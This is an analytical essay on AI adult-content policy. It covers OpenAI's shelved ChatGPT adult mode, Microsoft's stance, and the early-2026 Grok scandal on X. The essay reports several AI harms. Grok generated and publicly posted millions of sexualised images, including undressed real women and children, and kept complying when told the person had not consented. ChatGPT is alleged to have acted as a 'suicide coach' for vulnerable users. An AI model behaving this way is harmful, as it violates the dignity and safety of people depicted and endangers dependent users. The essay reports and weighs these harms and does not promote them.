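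On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, under the principle of treating adult users like adults. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and could relax the restrictions now that it had reduced the serious risks. The post surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder. Hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of outside experts to "help define what healthy interactions with AI should look like for all ages" (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025).

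OpenAI delayed the launch of adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again to work on other products, but said adult mode was still coming. On 25 or 26 March (accounts differ), the Financial Times reported that the company had put the plan on hold indefinitely. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI confirmed this.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision, so its plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT is shelved but not formally cancelled. Two headlines, Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), read as if the matter were closed. More than five months later, Crítica's *ChatGPT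 avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) still found no launch date, and the old restrictions still applied.

In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. The lawsuit makes it harder for OpenAI to justify a new risk to users' mental health, even though the allegations do not concern erotica.

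OpenAI faced several pressures over the mode in March. Some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", The Next Web reports, citing the Financial Times. Altman had suggested that erotica would bring growth and revenue. The age-prediction system was still letting too many minors through, and some employees could not reconcile the work with the company's mission. Ryan Beiermeister, then vice-president of product policy, had spoken against the mode, and OpenAI later dismissed her. According to Thubron, the company says it did so because of a sex-discrimination allegation, which she denies, and not because of her opposition.

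Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors mattered. OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week and was shifting towards business customers, so it might have dropped a risky consumer feature even if the age checks had worked.

### Text without pictures

The planned mode would have produced text only, with no explicit images, voice or video. According to Engadget's summary, an OpenAI spokesperson described the output to the Wall Street Journal as smut rather than pornography.

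Limiting adult content to text most benefits people who might otherwise be depicted in sexual images, because a text-only mode cannot produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A user could still request an explicit story about a named classmate and share it at school. The Take It Down Act would not cover the story, and nobody would mistake it for a recording, but it could still humiliate the classmate. Text services therefore also need a rule about real people, although failures of that rule do less harm than they would in an image generator.

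A text-only mode also cannot produce a lifelike picture of a child or alter a photograph of one. Federal law on child pornography concerns visual depictions, although prosecutors can bring an obscenity case over a written story. But the developers reportedly still had difficulty allowing erotica while blocking scenes of abuse, because a model has to recognise a minor or an unwilling character in prose too.

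The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and that when engineers used data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The Next Web calls these "illegal scenarios", but although the acts are crimes in many places, a story about fictional adults committing them is usually lawful in the United States. OpenAI could still reasonably refuse to write one. The engineers' difficulty is unsurprising after years of broad refusal, because a model trained to decline everything sexual has had little training in distinguishing a love scene from a rape scene.

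### Dependence as a harm to the adult user

The expert council unanimously opposed the adult mode when OpenAI briefed it in January 2026, according to The Decoder. Members argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it, concerns that applied whatever the medium. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead. Employees also worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and users neglecting real relationships.

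Better age checks would answer the objection about minors, but they would not address dependence among adults whose age the service has correctly identified. Banning illegal content would not address it either, because an affectionate sexual conversation with an invented partner breaks no law and injures nobody outside the conversation. An adult's request for one passes all four checks of a tiered policy, no matter how often the adult makes it.

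A rule aimed at dependence would have to be based on how people use the product. One possibility is to treat erotic fiction differently from a chatbot that plays the user's lover, since the advisers' worry applies mostly to the chatbot. A service could write a scene between two characters for a novelist but decline to act as the user's partner, as ChatGPT is already supposed to do with teenagers, or it could limit how long such role-play continues. The two uses would be hard to separate in practice, because a story told in the second person can easily become role-play.

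Altman replied that OpenAI is not "the elected moral police of the world". Adults drink, gamble and read what they like, and a company that withholds lawful material from them for their own good needs some evidence that it harms them. So far there is little. OpenAI says it paused the product to do the research first, although it had announced the product five months before the pause.

Refusing erotica does not prevent dependence. In October 2025, before any adult mode could have had an effect, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. By March 2026 the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) describes one complaint, which alleges that a man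 came to treat the chatbot as a friend and confidante before it became a "suicide coach". Courts have not yet tested these claims. If they are even partly right, the danger comes from the simulated relationship, and sex is one of several things that could deepen it.

### Developers that kept adult content closed

Most large developers never offered an adult mode. Thubron's 2024 article *OpenAI considers letting users create AI-generated porn* described strict filters against explicit material as the norm among mainstream companies. Google and Anthropic still ban explicit material for all users, but their published policies give no reasons for the ban.

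Nine days after Altman's post, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told a conference that Microsoft would not provide simulated erotica and that other companies would build it. He linked the decision to his wider concern about chatbots that seem conscious and invite people to treat them as persons, which is similar to the objection of OpenAI's own advisers. In a CNN interview published the same day, he said he wanted to make an AI that parents would trust their children to use.

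His second reason is about the product and its audience, and does not depend on the claim that erotica harms adults. It suits a company that sells mainly to offices and schools. Microsoft also gives up little by making this decision, so the decision is weak evidence that the company considers the risks unmanageable.

### Grok and the photographs on X

xAI took far fewer precautions. In August 2025 it launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a setting called "spicy". Jess Weatherbed of The Verge tried it within days and got topless videos of Taylor Swift, although she had not asked for nudity. The app required no proof of her age. xAI's own policy at the time banned pornographic depictions of a person's likeness.

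Most of Grok's output attracted less attention that autumn. According to The Independent, X released a feature on 29 December that let users alter photographs with Grok. Two days later Musk posted a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users began asking Grok's account to undress women and children in photographs other people had posted, and the account posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Their newspaper, The New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, separately estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual.

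| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | One AI model found images of women and another judged whether they were sexual; people then checked a selection | AI-assisted analysis of the sample, scaled up to all images |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | People of any age or sex in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
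| Share found | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

The two estimates are compatible because the larger one covers more days and more kinds of people. Sampling error has little effect on the larger estimate, since a random sample of 20,000 measures a share of 65% to within a percentage point. The figure for children is less exact. The center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to more than 23,000, but with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

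Neither total is a count of NCII. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, and some users will have edited pictures of themselves or of invented people. The Times apparently used OpenAI's moderation service to judge the images, since its article links to it. That service has a single sexual label for pictures, so researchers measuring the scandal had to use the same merged category as the companies they were studying.

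If only one in ten of the images in the Times's figure of 1.8 million showed a real woman who had not consented, Grok would still have published 180,000 such images in nine days. By comparison, MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, though videos and still images are not strictly comparable. Grok also published its images on a mainstream network, often in reply to the woman's own post.

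### What xAI answered and what it changed

X at first blamed its users. At the start of January, its safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Users do bear responsibility for such requests, but X did more than host a picture that someone had uploaded, because its own model made the picture and its own account posted it.

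Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero", according to The Media Leader. He referred only to naked images, whereas the center counted sexualised images, which include a child in underwear or swimwear in a sexual context. His statement and the center's estimate could therefore both be correct.

The restrictions came in stages:

- On 8 or 9 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but a subscription fee is evidence of neither consent nor age.
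- On 14 January it barred everyone, subscribers included, from using Grok's account on X to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Afterwards Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits, as Conger and colleagues found.
- During 2026, after talks with the British regulator Ofcom, the company blocked pornographic image generation in the separate Grok app for people in Britain. It also stopped its companion chatbots, such as Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

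Accounts of the separate Grok app conflict. Ofcom states that in January the company, since renamed SpaceXAI, also restricted images of real people in revealing clothes on the app. Conger and colleagues, writing on 22 January, report that the new limits did not extend to the app or the website. The company may have announced a restriction that did not yet work. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters later tested Grok with photographs of its own reporters and found that it still produced sexualised images, even when told that the person had not consented.

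In Britain, the app went from offering sexual images to everyone to blocking them, without ever limiting them to users who had passed an age check. Blocking a country's internet addresses costs less than checking adults' ages, but it denies lawful material to every adult there.

Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in India and the United States began inquiries. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January.

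In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October, with no provisional finding. If Ofcom finds against X, it could fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom could examine what Grok posted on X, where other users see it, but could not investigate illegal images made inside the separate Grok app because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots.

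### Did permitting adult content cause it?

Critics of adult modes can point to Weatherbed's test, in which she selected a sexual setting and the model undressed a real woman without being asked to. Allowing sexual content thus led to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A model that refuses all nudity cannot do this, so a general ban still prevents such images when developers have not considered consent or their safeguards for it fail. An image model that can draw sexual scenes also has the abilities that make child sexual abuse imagery possible, which is the argument for keeping images of children and pornography separate in training data.

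Reuters's test gives this reading some support. In an early round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. None of the companies behind those three offered pornographic images. But their refusals typically warned against editing people without consent, so they seem to have had a consent check that Grok lacked.

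The timing suggests that a new way of editing photographs, rather than the policy on erotica, led to the surge in images. The number of images rose fourteenfold in late December, when the "spicy" setting had existed for almost five months and X had allowed consensual adult content for even longer. Anybody on X could now alter a stranger's photograph by replying to it, and Musk had advertised the idea, while the policy on erotica had stayed the same.

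Many of the pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, which a ban on pornography would not have caught. The EU's new prohibition has a similar gap for partial nudity. Only a rule about consent can distinguish a harmless bikini picture that a woman posted of herself from a degrading one that a stranger made to mock her.

Companies that banned pornography had the same weakness. WIRED reported in December 2025, shortly before sexualized images spread widely on X, that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that non-consensual AI images on the network extend well beyond Grok. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's chatbot caused a public scandal as large as Grok's, probably because the chatbots returned the pictures privately and the companies did not promote them.

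Grok's failure came from a missing check on the people in the photographs, which should have stopped it from sexualising anyone who looked like a child. Checking users' ages would have kept some teenagers from making the pictures, but it would not have protected anyone shown in them. Ofcom found that unverified accounts on X could sometimes reach age-gated pornography, a fault X fixed, but said this was "not directly related" to the reports about Grok.

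On balance, the lack of a working rule about real people explains the scale of what happened, and the permissive policy made the results worse and removed a backup safeguard. The 14 January remedy fits this view, since X stopped its public account from making most bikini edits while the company still allowed sexual content elsewhere. But Reuters's later results suggest that a rule about consent is hard to enforce in a model built to be permissive.

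xAI allowed adult content without safeguards, and OpenAI stopped work on its adult tier before any user could try it, so neither company has tested such a tier with safeguards in place. OpenAI's text-only design would have prevented a failure like Grok's, but nobody outside the company knows whether its filters and age checks would have worked, or how many adults would have come to depend on it.
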